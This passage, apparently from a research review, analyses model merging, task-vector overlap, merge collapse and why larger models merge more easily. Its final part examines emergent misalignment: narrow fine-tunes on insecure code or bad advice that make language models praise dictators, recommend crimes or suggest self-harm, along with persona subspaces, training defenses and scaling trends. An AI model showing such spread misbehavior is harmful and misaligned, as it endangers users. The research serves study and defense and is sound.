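Many fine-tunes can share a direction even when the pairwise cosines between their task vectors are small. Suppose a hundred task vectors of equal length all have a cosine of 0.1 with each other. Each pair is nearly orthogonal, but one shared direction accounts for about 11% of the total squared length. If the vectors were orthogonal, any direction would account for at most 1%. The 11% comes from the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between every pair of task vectors. For $k$ unit vectors with a common cosine $c$, that eigenvalue is $1+(k-1)c$, which here is 10.9 out of a total of 100.

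Successful compression might seem like evidence of such sharing. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) replaced a set of task vectors with a smaller set of basis vectors, each a weighted average of the originals. Merges using half as many vectors sometimes did better than merges using the full set, and those using a quarter as many kept up to 97% of the full set's performance.

These results don't require the task vectors to share any directions. Averaging eight orthogonal task vectors in pairs gives four vectors that add up to half the original sum, so doubling the scaling factor produces exactly the same merged model. Compression can therefore leave a merged model unchanged, whatever the angles between the task vectors.

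Subtraction requires recovering an individual task vector, which is a stricter test of overlap. If the original vectors are orthogonal and equally long, approximating them with linear combinations of a quarter as many vectors loses at least three quarters of their total squared length. Accurate recovery from a small set would therefore be evidence that the task vectors overlap. The error bound that Zeng and colleagues prove for subtraction depends on how accurate the recovery is.

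A low cosine can also hide complete overlap in the part of a task vector that affects behavior. Suppose that two fine-tunes make an identical useful change of length 1, and that each adds its own random drift of length 3 in directions that don't affect the outputs. Their cosine is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+3^2}=0.1$$

although they do exactly the same thing. Large amounts of drift are plausible, given how much of a task vector DARE can discard. If larger models accumulate more drift relative to the useful change, their cosines will fall even if the overlap stays the same.

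Comparing cosines across model sizes would therefore need two reference points at each size. The sign-flipping baseline gives the value expected by chance, and two fine-tunes on the same task with different random seeds give the value for complete overlap. In the example with drift, the second reference would also be 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 between different tasks would mean no separation. If larger models store fine-tunes more separately, the cosine between different tasks should fall relative to the same-task value as size grows. Even then, researchers would have to measure directly how fine-tuning on each task affects outputs on the other.

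## Other reasons why larger models merge more easily

Cosine similarity ignores the length of task vectors, yet length is a better predictor of merge failure than the amount of conflict between the fine-tuned models. Larger models might therefore merge well because fine-tuning changes them less, not because they store each fine-tuned behavior separately. Four other explanations also don't require separate storage. The loss may be flatter around a larger model's weights, redundant weights may tolerate disturbance, the base model may already do the task, or fine-tuning may stay nearly linear in wide networks. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

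| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Shorter updates | Giving task vectors the same length relative to the base weights at every size removes the advantage |
| Flatter loss | Weight changes of the same relative length do less harm in larger models |
| Redundant weights | Larger models keep a skill after losing more of its task vector |
| Head start | Normalized performance rises with size, but the share of the fine-tuning gain that survives doesn't |
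| Near-linear fine-tuning | Half a task vector gives about half the change in output |
| Separate storage | At equal effect on its own task, a task vector changes other tasks less in larger models |

### Predicting which merges collapse

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on task vector length. It studies destructive merges, in which the merged model does much worse than the base model. Its recipe first shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest one. It then averages them, multiplies the average by a coefficient $c$, normally $1/k$ for $k$ experts, and adds the result to the base model. With two experts, each shrunken task vector is therefore normally added at a quarter of its strength. The recipe merges only the feed-forward layers and leaves the attention modules at their base values.

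The team's measure of interference is a quantity computed from weights. At weight $p$, it is the variance of the task vectors across experts:

$$I^p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\tau_i^{\,p})^2-\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i^{\,p}\Big)^2$$

The first term is the mean squared change and the second is the square of the mean change, so the difference is the part that averaging cancels. To turn this into a prediction, the team assumes that every task vector consists of a shared signal plus independent noise. If the noise has variance $v$ at each weight, the average of $k$ task vectors has noise with variance $v/k$. Multiplying by $c$ gives a standard deviation of $c\sqrt{v/k}$. The score puts the measured variance, averaged over weights, in place of $v$:

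$$\text{score}=c\sqrt{\bar I/k}$$

In a model with two weights, the task vectors (6, 2) and (2, −6), measured in thousandths, are orthogonal and equally long. The experts change the first weight by 6 and 2, which have a variance of 4, and the second by 2 and −6, which have a variance of 16. The average variance is 10, so with $c=0.5$ the score is $0.5\sqrt{10/2}\approx1.12$ thousandths. Doubling both vectors gives (12, 4) and (4, −12). The angle is still 90° and the signs still conflict at one of the two weights, but the average variance quadruples and the score doubles to 2.24 thousandths, which is above the study's threshold of 1.9 thousandths for predicting a collapse.

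The team applied the score to 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning that the merged model's average over six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the base model's or that the merged model became very bad at predicting ordinary text. The other fifteen stayed within a point of the base model or beat it. The score exceeded the threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and for none of the other fifteen.

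The team set the threshold using the first nine merges, then made fourteen predictions before testing the merged models. Twelve were correct. Always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times, so the score's advantage came from its three predictions of collapse, all of which were correct. Both errors were collapses that the score missed. All seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models, and four of them included the same 7B coding expert. No merge in the other three families collapsed, so the threshold's ability to predict collapses there is untested.

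### Length and conflict

The team also compared the score with other statistics. For each one, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen destructive merge has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless statistic would get 0.5.

| Statistic | Probability |
|---|---|
| Typical size of the experts' changes, times $c/\sqrt{k}$ | 1.00 |
| Typical size of the average change, times $c/\sqrt{k}$ | 1.00 |
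| The score, based on variance | 0.98 |
| Share of the variance due to opposite signs | 0.25 |
| Share of the changes that averaging cancels | 0.08 |

Both measures of conflict predicted collapse in the wrong direction, since destructive merges usually had less conflict than harmless ones. This is partly due to the design, because merges of more experts have more sign conflicts but also use a smaller $c$, which protects them. Among merges of two experts, the published values give 0.34 instead of 0.25 for opposite signs, which is closer to 0.5 but still on the wrong side of it.

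A likely reason is that short fine-tunes on unrelated tasks change the weights in nearly random directions. The changes then have opposite signs at about half of the weights, but they are too small for this to matter. The math and coding experts for Qwen2.5-7B had opposite signs at only 42% of weights, yet the merged model scored 49.5, compared with 68.0 for the base model.

The size of the experts' changes separated the merges that collapsed from those that didn't in all 22 cases, while the variance score missed two collapses. In those two, the experts had made large and nearly identical changes, so there was little variance between them. One of these merges combined the coding expert with its own instruction-tuned version and scored 39.3, against 68.1 for the base model. Competition for the same weights can't explain these two collapses, because the experts agreed almost completely.

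Adding Qwen's general instruction-tuned model to the math and coding pair raised the average score from 49.5 to 68.6. Its task vector was much shorter than the other two, so the recipe shrank them to match. When the team scaled the original pair's average task vector down to 2.2% of its length, the merged model did as well as the base model. Such a merge is harmless mainly because it hardly changes the base model, so "harmless" in this study doesn't mean that the merged model kept the experts' skills.

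Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, found a similar collapse with only one task vector. They took the Qwen2.5 base model and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5 trillion additional tokens, and tested models at points on the straight line between their weights. At 7B, the base model solved 63.4% of a set of programming problems and the coding model solved 68.8%, but the model two fifths of the way along solved only 18.2%. Its average on four general tests was also more than 20 points below that of either original model. They found a similar drop at 1.5B and 3B.

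The collapse happened without a second expert to interfere, and having more weights didn't prevent it in this range of sizes. Ordinary fine-tuning was much safer. When the same team fine-tuned a 1.7B model on math for up to 20,000 steps, accuracy changed smoothly along the line from the starting model to every checkpoint.

Shorter updates can explain the size trend only if updates shrink as models grow. In the merge-collapse study's one loosely matched comparison, the team merged Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned model with the instruction-tuned coding model at 3B and 14B. The score was 12% lower at 14B (0.067 thousandths) than at 3B (0.076 thousandths). That is a small difference for nearly five times as many weights, and the team measured it after shrinking the longer task vector. Wider layers also tend to have smaller individual weights, so the changes may not be any smaller relative to the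 base model.

### How long the experts trained

Varying the length of training changes the size of an update without changing the model's size. In a controlled test, the merge-collapse team continued pre-training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the pair's score was 0.7 thousandths and merging did little harm, with the merged model at 55.4 against the base model's 56.1. The pair's score had been growing roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. At that rate, it would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens.

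The team then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for about another billion tokens. Both experts got better at predicting their own kind of text, but the score rose to 5.2 thousandths and the merged model fell to 35.8. The number of weights and the two subjects stayed the same, so neither can explain the collapse. The second phase changed both the learning rate and the amount of training, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A high learning rate alone isn't always enough to cause a collapse. Merging two supervised fine-tunes at 7B still did no harm when the team trained them at ten times the usual rate.

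The best training length also depends on the merging rule. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* compares Qwen 3.5 experts at 0.8B, 2B and 4B, trained with LoRA for a quarter to five times the length that minimized their held-out loss (the optimum). Averaging worked best with experts trained for less than the optimum, and its score had fallen by 14 to 23 points at five times the optimum. TIES worked best with experts trained well past the optimum, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with experts trained to the optimum. The best length for TIES also increased with model size, from 1.5–3 times the optimum at 0.8B to 3–5 times at 4B.

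The team suggests that many of the changes overtraining adds are small or conflict between experts, so TIES removes them while averaging keeps a share of them. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* had found the opposite for TIES on older and smaller models. The two studies used different models, LoRA settings and learning rates, so overtraining may help TIES in only one of these setups.

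The merging rule can determine whether there is a size effect. With experts at their optimum, averaging kept 63% of their average score at 0.8B and 81% at 4B, while TIES kept 88% at 0.8B and 86% at 4B. Both rules merged the same experts, so the experts' changes can't by themselves explain the trend under averaging. A 4B model may better tolerate the changes that averaging keeps and TIES removes.

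### The head start of a larger base model

The math scores from the same experiments show how the effect of a better base model can look like an effect of size. The merges in the table combine all five experts with task arithmetic. The last three rows use experts whose training was stopped at a quarter of the optimal length, which gave the best math result at every size. Both sets of percentages are relative to the fully trained expert.

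| Math | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's score | 10.5 | 21.8 | 61.6 |
| Expert's score at the optimum | 38.2 | 52.9 | 78.0 |
| **Experts at the optimum:** merged score | 24.3 | 32.9 | 66.4 |
| Normalized performance | 64% | 62% | 85% |
| Share of the gain kept | 50% | 36% | 29% |
| **Experts stopped early:** merged score | 28.6 | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Normalized performance | 75% | 81% | 95% |
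| Share of the gain kept | 65% | 68% | 76% |

With fully trained experts, the 4B merge had much higher normalized performance than the 0.8B merge but kept a smaller share of what fine-tuning had added. Its normalized performance was higher because the base model already had 79% of the expert's score at 4B, compared with only 27% at 0.8B. The head-start explanation predicts this pattern.

Stopping the experts early reverses the trend in the last row, with the larger merged model also keeping more of the gain. These results cover only one task, and the 4B expert had gained only 16.4 points, so an error of one point in the merged score would change the share kept by 6 percentage points. Even so, the same models and rule can support either conclusion about size, depending on how long the experts trained.

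### Flat loss and redundant weights

A merge might also do less harm in a larger model because the model tolerates weight changes in general. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights and rescoring the models on knowledge, math, coding and safety. The scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. This flat region, which they call a basin, appeared and widened as models grew. In a 0.5B model, the scores changed smoothly instead.

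The basin appears when the test marks each answer right or wrong, but the surface was smooth when Chen and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigns to answers. A model can assign a lower probability to an answer and still give it, so merging can raise the loss without lowering the benchmark score. A larger model could therefore have better normalized performance after merging than a smaller one, even if merging raised the loss of both by the same amount.

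A model that tolerates random changes may not tolerate another expert's task vector. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction in each model, and a short step along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions were less harmful than this worst direction but more harmful than random ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, they rescaled several fine-tuning changes to the same length as the random changes. The change that produced Qwen's official long-context version was about as harmless as the random changes, but the change from one pass over a general instruction dataset did damage at shorter distances.

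DARE gives another way to test tolerance, because randomly dropping entries amounts to adding noise. At a drop rate of $p_{\text{drop}}$, the noise in an entry $\tau^p$ has a variance of

$$\frac{p_{\text{drop}}}{1-p_{\text{drop}}}\,(\tau^p)^2$$

At a drop rate of 90%, the fraction is 9, so the noise is about three times as long as the task vector. At 99%, the noise is about ten times as long. An expert that still works after this has tolerated a large random disturbance, so redundancy and a flat loss describe much the same property.

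Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models tolerated higher drop rates. Layer width alone could produce this, even if fine-tuned behaviors aren't stored separately. Suppose the task vector adds $n$ equal contributions to a layer's output. Dropping 90% of them at random leaves a relative error of about $3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 9% for 1,024 contributions and 3% for 8,192. If the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, width doesn't help in this way.

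If a random tenth of a task vector's entries reproduces a behavior, no particular small set of weights contains that behavior. High drop rates therefore count against this version of separate storage. The behavior could still have its own direction spread over many weights, since the thinned task vector keeps a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original.

How well a model tolerates dropping entries from a task vector also depends on the vector's length. For the Qwen2.5-7B math and coding pair, the merge-collapse study reports that the average score fell from 49.5 without dropping to 39.2 after dropping half of the entries and 30.0 after dropping 90%. The noise from dropping grows in proportion to the task vectors, which were already long enough here to break the model. Anyone comparing drop rates across model sizes therefore has to check whether the larger models' experts simply have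 smaller changes.

### Nearly linear fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may stay closer to linear in larger models, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggested, because it spreads the change over more weights. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, worked out what this would mean for merging. Suppose that two experts, A and B, each take one step of gradient descent on their full training sets, with learning rate $\eta$. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of their losses at the base model, the sum of the task vectors is

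$$\tau_A+\tau_B=-\eta\,(g_A+g_B)$$

One step of joint training on both tasks makes exactly the same change. The two methods differ from the second step on. Each expert then uses a gradient that only its own first step has altered, while joint training uses gradients that both tasks have altered. If $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians of the two losses, the difference after two steps is approximately

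$$\eta^2\,(H_A g_B+H_B g_A)$$

The first term is how much a step on task B changes the slope of task A's loss, and the second is the reverse. If both are small, merging is nearly as good as joint training. But joint training can make one task worse while improving another when their gradients conflict, so nearly matching it doesn't mean the experts are separable.

Zhou and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned for a single pass through the data merged about as well as fully trained ones. The gradients over the first five passes also stayed close in direction to the first pass's gradient, with cosines above 0.8. These findings fit the good results of averaging undertrained language experts, but they don't establish an effect of model size. Zhou and colleagues' upper limit on the second-order difference grows with the number of passes and the size of the layers' weight matrices,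 and it contains no term that shrinks with width.

The evidence that larger models are more linear is indirect. Linearized fine-tuning improved merges of the largest CLIP model less than merges of the smaller ones, as one would expect if ordinary fine-tuning of the largest model was already closer to linear. But along the straight line from Qwen2.5's weights to those of its coding version, performance collapses partway and then recovers, which wouldn't happen if outputs changed in proportion to the weights. Even a 7B model is therefore far from linear over an update that large.

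### Which explanations the size comparisons exclude

The size comparisons fully rule out few of these explanations. The comparison of two PaLM-2 base models, each with 8 billion weights, shows that spare room isn't the only cause. A head start probably explains much of the trend in normalized performance, both in the PaLM-2 results and in the math scores above, but it can't easily explain the better merges that Bolton and colleagues found at 111B.

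Larger models might also merge more easily because their updates are shorter or their loss is flatter. Either should reduce $\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$, the quantity behind the tail of the merging scaling law, but the fits of Wang and colleagues show it nearly constant from 0.5B to 32B in most domains. Opposite changes could have canceled out, for example if updates became shorter while the loss became steeper. Otherwise, neither explanation applies to those experts when merging is measured by loss. The wider basins that Chen and colleagues found could still improve benchmark scores.

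The best argument for separability is that some of these explanations describe how it might arise. Suppose a small and a large model learn a task equally well, but the large model needs an update only half as long and changes half as many answers on other tasks. Its task vector is then more separable by the formal definition, which depends only on outputs. The merge-collapse results don't contradict this, because they show that long updates can break a model altogether, while the definition requires separability only within some range of scaling factors.

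That reply supports the claim that fine-tuned behaviors are separable in function, though more intense training could undo that separability, as it did for the Japanese and biomedical pair. It doesn't support the idea that each behavior has its own weight directions. A model that kept its fine-tunes in separate directions should tolerate a task vector from an unrelated task at least as well as random noise of the same length. Qwen2.5-7B failed a version of this test because the instruction dataset harmed its other abilities more than noise did. Repeating the comparison at several sizes, with experts that had learned their tasks equally well, would show whether that extra harm disappears as models grow.

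## Whether narrowly trained misbehavior stays in its own weight directions

Emergent misalignment is a counterexample to separability, because a narrow fine-tune changes behavior far outside its own task. If larger models stored fine-tuned behaviors more separately, the misbehavior should spread less in them. In most published comparisons within a model family, it spreads about as far or farther in the larger model.

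### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or suggested that users hurt themselves when asked about unrelated subjects. As a control, the team fine-tuned another copy on nearly identical code, but with requests that said the code was for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that this framing made most of the broad misalignment disappear. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't explain why the misbehavior spread to unrelated subjects.

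The reported rates depend heavily on the questions. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment but at least 50 on coherence. The misaligned share was 20% on eight questions the team had picked out and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. The gap was widest when they asked the model to make a wish or to say what it would do as ruler of the world. Both copies still refused about 98 to 99% of harmful requests, so the fine-tune hadn't simply undone the model's safety training.

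A single task vector could change a model's behavior everywhere in two ways. It could change weights that other behaviors also use, which would be a failure of separate storage, or it could lie in its own directions and store something general. Suppose that fine-tuning on French legal documents made a model answer every question in French. The change would affect every answer even if no other fine-tune used those weight directions. So even if larger models store fine-tuned behaviors more separately, that doesn't guarantee that a misbehavior is contained.

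Nadaf draws a similar contrast. On the "accumulation" account, training changes weights that serve the narrow task, and some of those weights also happen to affect unrelated behavior. On the "inference" account, the bad examples are evidence about the kind of author writing, and training shifts a general representation of the author that the model uses on every subject.

### A persona subspace in the activations

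Nadaf looked for such a representation in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, not its weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text, and each layer of this model outputs 5,120 of them per token.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after an instruction that described its writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described its writer as careful. Because the text of the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the writer. For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code), the four strongest directions among these differences make up a "persona subspace".

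The four subjects' subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means that two subspaces coincide. Random subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across subjects (0.801), but about 82% of the shared persona directions lay outside the shared style directions.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the persona subspace from the activations at three layers. Separate runs filtered the weight gradient instead, so that training couldn't change the weights along the subspace. The last column of the table is a score for how consistently the model gives the kind of bad advice it was trained on.

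| Training run | Broad misalignment | Narrow behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| **Weight-gradient runs:** unfiltered | 26.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from gradient | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the persona subspace kept in gradient | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Removing a random subspace of the same rank from the activations left broad misalignment at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the activations of the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So these few activation directions strongly influence broad misbehavior.

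However, the removal didn't separate the broad misbehavior from the narrow one, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice. That would make sense if reckless advice on one subject were part of the same general disposition. But Nadaf measured both behaviors on the same alignment scale, so anything that raised alignment overall would lower both misbehavior scores. The removal might also have left the model unable to portray a bad character at all, which the experiment didn't test.

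### The same directions in the weights

Blocking the subspace in the weight gradient had practically no effect. A plausible reason is that the subspace existed before fine-tuning, so the model already had weights that write into it. Training can use those weights without changing them. If such a weight equals 1 and its input is 0.2, it writes 0.2 into the subspace. Changes in an earlier layer can raise the input to 0.8, and the output along the subspace quadruples although the weight itself hasn't moved. A direction in the activations therefore doesn't correspond to one fixed set of weight changes. (The two kinds of run also differed in which matrices they trained, so each is comparable only with its own baseline.)

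Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning. The first was meant to delete a general bad disposition but keep the ability to portray a bad author. The ability fell slightly more than the disposition, though the difference was within the margin of error. The second subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions. That part was only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it didn't reduce broad misalignment. The third cleared the persona directions from the matrices that write into the activations. Injecting the subspace still made the edited model misbehave at the same dose as before, and when the persona subspace was extracted again, about 97% of it lay within the directions that the edit had cleared.

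These failures cover only one choice of weight directions, which overlaps with the actual misalignment update about as little as random directions would. The update is roughly a hundred times more concentrated in another small set of directions, which Nadaf built from three harmful fine-tunes on different subjects and calls the "write core". Blocking changes along the write core during training lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers more than three times as much as blocking changes along random directions, though the statistical support is borderline (p = 0.052 when the unit is the question). Blocking the write core also cut a measure of the model's ability to portray a bad character from 9.31 to 3.50. No experiment has edited the write core after training.

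The write core is the closest thing here to a place in the weights where the misbehavior is stored, and harmful fine-tunes on different subjects share it rather than each having its own. Activation measurements support this. After a correction for what all three fine-tunes had in common, the shifts they produced had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates of the same form.

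All of these results come from a single-author preprint that tested one model at one size, fine-tuned only with LoRA. Emergent misalignment from code is also weak in that model. Nadaf's insecure-code fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational controls 4.5 to 8.0%, whereas the original experiments found more misalignment from insecure code than from the controls. Many of the finer measurements therefore use probabilities instead of judged answers.

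### Small cosines with visible effects

In a linearized model, interference depends on the angle between an update and the gradients on other inputs. Nadaf measured such an angle using questions unrelated to the training data. The margin for each question is the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. The table gives the cosine between the margin's gradient and the first training step on different texts.

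| Direction of the step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code, link to the requests destroyed | 0.032 |

A cosine of 0.019 is an angle of 88.9°, which is nearly orthogonal, but it is more than 6,000 times the random value. Such a small cosine can still matter. If a step in the best possible direction would raise the margin by 50 nats (units of natural logarithm), a step of the same length at a cosine of 0.02 would raise it by 1 nat, making the misaligned answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one. These first-step readings also predicted fairly well which questions' margins would move most over 375 steps of training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

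Ordinary chat has a higher cosine than insecure code, so the cosines don't rank texts by how harmful they are. Comparing insecure code with its educational version isolates the effect of intent, and that difference was only about 7% of what the two had in common. The finished updates from the three harmful fine-tunes, which do make the model broadly misaligned, pointed toward the misaligned answers only a fifth to a seventh as strongly as a first training step on insecure code. The size of a cosine alone therefore doesn't establish whether a fine-tune will have a broad or harmful effect.

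### Training on four subjects or merging four updates

Nadaf also compared joint training with merging. He trained one model on bad data from all four subjects, about 230,000 tokens. He then trained four others on one subject each, using the same amount of data as that subject had in the mixture, and merged their updates with task arithmetic. He also trained a model on a benign mixture of the same size and variety. The table shows how much each method raised the log probability of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. The last two values for the benign mixture are calculated from the reported differences.

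| Rise in log probability (nats) | Joint training | Merge | Benign mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 128.2 | 115.6 | 115.2 |
| Aligned answers | 83.9 | 62.1 | about 77 |
| Margin (misaligned minus aligned) | 44.3 | 53.5 | about 38 |

The merge moved these answers a long way, which four fully separable updates would not have done. But benign training also moved them a long way, so most of the movement has nothing to do with misbehavior. The informative result is that joint training exceeded the merge by 12.6 nats on misaligned answers.

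Zhou and colleagues showed that joint training differs from merging because each subject's updates change the gradients for the others. If the jointly trained model gives more misaligned answers than the merged model, this implies that the subjects interacted during training in a way that favored those answers. That result would fit a single disposition that all four subjects reinforce better than it would fit four separately stored behaviors.

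This evidence is weak, though. On the full margin the sign reverses, and the merged model is 9.2 nats more inclined toward misaligned answers than the jointly trained one, because merging raised the aligned answers less. Nadaf had chosen the misaligned half as the main measure in advance, but the excess was well below the size set beforehand as meaningful. In judged answers, the jointly trained model was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one subject and 1.0% for the benign mixture. The difference between the joint and single-subject models wasn't statistically reliable.

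The merge raised misaligned answers less than three of the four single-subject updates did on their own. If each update had acted on these answers independently, the effects should have added up. The updates may have interfered with each other, or they may all have changed the same thing in the model, so that one update was enough to produce the full effect. The second explanation is at least as likely, because single-subject training reaches its full effect on this measure very quickly.

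### Training a narrow-only version

A model can learn to misbehave mostly on one subject, but ordinary fine-tuning tends not to produce this result. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite Soligo and colleagues' explanation that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than misalignment confined to one subject, and is a more stable solution. Soligo and colleagues could confine the misbehavior to one subject by adding a penalty during training, but it spread after a little further training without the penalty.

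Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to keep trained misbehavior narrow. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, then tested it on general questions and on held-out questions from the same subject. Their best method mixed in 5% extra benign examples, chosen because other misaligned models predicted them much worse than the aligned model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

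| Training data | Ordinary: general | Ordinary: own subject | Benign data added: general | Benign data added: own subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 51.6 | 0.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 22.7 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 51.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 16.8 | 1.3 | 18.2 |

Adding the examples removed nearly all of the general misbehavior but left misbehavior at full strength on the subject the model was trained to misbehave on. The weights of a 7B model can therefore store misbehavior that is mostly confined to one subject. The separation came from the training data, which included examples of where not to misbehave.

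Other methods had worse side effects. A penalty for changing the model's output probabilities reduced general misalignment by about 90%, but also halved the insecure code and prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators. Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to encode it, worked well for code, but for legal advice it reduced the narrow behavior from 22.7% to 3.9%.

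Stopping training early can also keep a behavior narrow. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment from insecure code in seven of their training runs on open models. At the last checkpoint where each model was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. With reckless medical advice, misalignment on their benchmark appeared early, and no checkpoint combined at least 90% of the skill with normal behavior elsewhere. The benchmark's questions are about harm and safety, so some of the misalignment it measures after medical training may be the same recklessness the models were trained to show.

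Finding no significant misalignment on a short test is weak evidence that misbehavior is contained. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, with about 400 test items for each, and left out items from the training subject. Averaged over eight models, those trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but their discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Kaczér and colleagues used the same eight questions, in three formats each, so their narrow-only models may be less narrow than they appear.

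### Where the misbehavior spreads

Misbehavior learned in narrow fine-tuning spreads more by task than by topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers for each of twelve combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), then tested each model on all twelve. Models trained on harmful medical tutoring also tended to give harmful tutoring on finance and sports, but misbehaved less when asked for a critique. Misbehavior transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both tell the user what to do.

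Fine-tuning may therefore confine a misbehavior within different boundaries than a developer expects. A developer who trains on medical data and then tests only medical summaries and financial critiques could conclude that the misbehavior is contained, and miss it in financial advice. A low rate of misbehavior is also weak evidence about how the model stores it when the request leaves little room for harm. For example, a summary of a math passage is hard to make dangerous without making it incoherent.

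Askin and colleagues also built an artificial language in which they could control how similar the tasks and topics were. They trained a small model on it from scratch, taught it one of two valid answers for every task, and then fine-tuned it toward the other answer for a single combination of task and topic. Task similarity again affected how far the change spread more than topic similarity did. The change also spread to more topics when the model had learned the task well before fine-tuning. This evidence comes from six tasks in a toy setting, but if the pattern carries over, misbehavior should spread more widely in larger models, since they usually learn tasks better.

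The effects of corrective training spread across tasks even more easily than misalignment had. Fine-tuning the misaligned language models on good answers from almost any one combination brought misalignment close to zero on a broad test set, whichever task had caused it. If each harmful behavior were stored in its own place in the weights, training on good summaries of sports articles shouldn't correct bad medical advice.

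### Emergent misalignment by model size

Several studies have compared models of different sizes within the same family. The table shows results from three of them, each using a different measure. Kaczér and colleagues report the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, here averaged over their four datasets. Domingues and colleagues report the average increase in eight misbehaviors over thirteen datasets, as a share of the largest possible increase. The values for Schreiber and Goldstein show how many points lower models scored on a ten-point alignment scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, averaged over two runs where both exist. In every row, higher values mean that the misbehavior spread more widely.

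| Study and family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczér and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 18.8% (7B) | 30.3% (32B) |
| Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3 | 0.236 (8B) | 0.197 (32B) |
| Domingues and colleagues, Gemma 3 | 0.217 (4B) | 0.220 (12B) |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, Qwen3 | 0.0 (4B) | 0.3 (30B), 1.1 (235B) |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, Llama, pretrained | 0.1 (8B) | 1.5 (70B) |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.2 (8B) | 0.0 (70B) |
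| Schreiber and Goldstein, GPT-OSS | −1.0 (20B) | 0.2 (120B) |

Only Qwen3 in the second row shows a clear decrease, and it is modest. The Gemma models are tied, and the differences for instruction-tuned Llama and GPT-OSS are mostly within the noise. The other three comparisons show an increase. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment from code across all thirteen of their models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200B. For medical advice, the correlation was 0.90 across twelve models. They caution that the code correlation depends on the few models above 200B. They also cite two earlier studies that disagree with each other. In 2025, Chua and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on harmful medical data and found a misalignment rate of about 42% at 32B, compared with 0 to 9% at 8B. The other study, of models from 1B to 32B, found a trend toward less misalignment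 in larger models, but it was not statistically significant.

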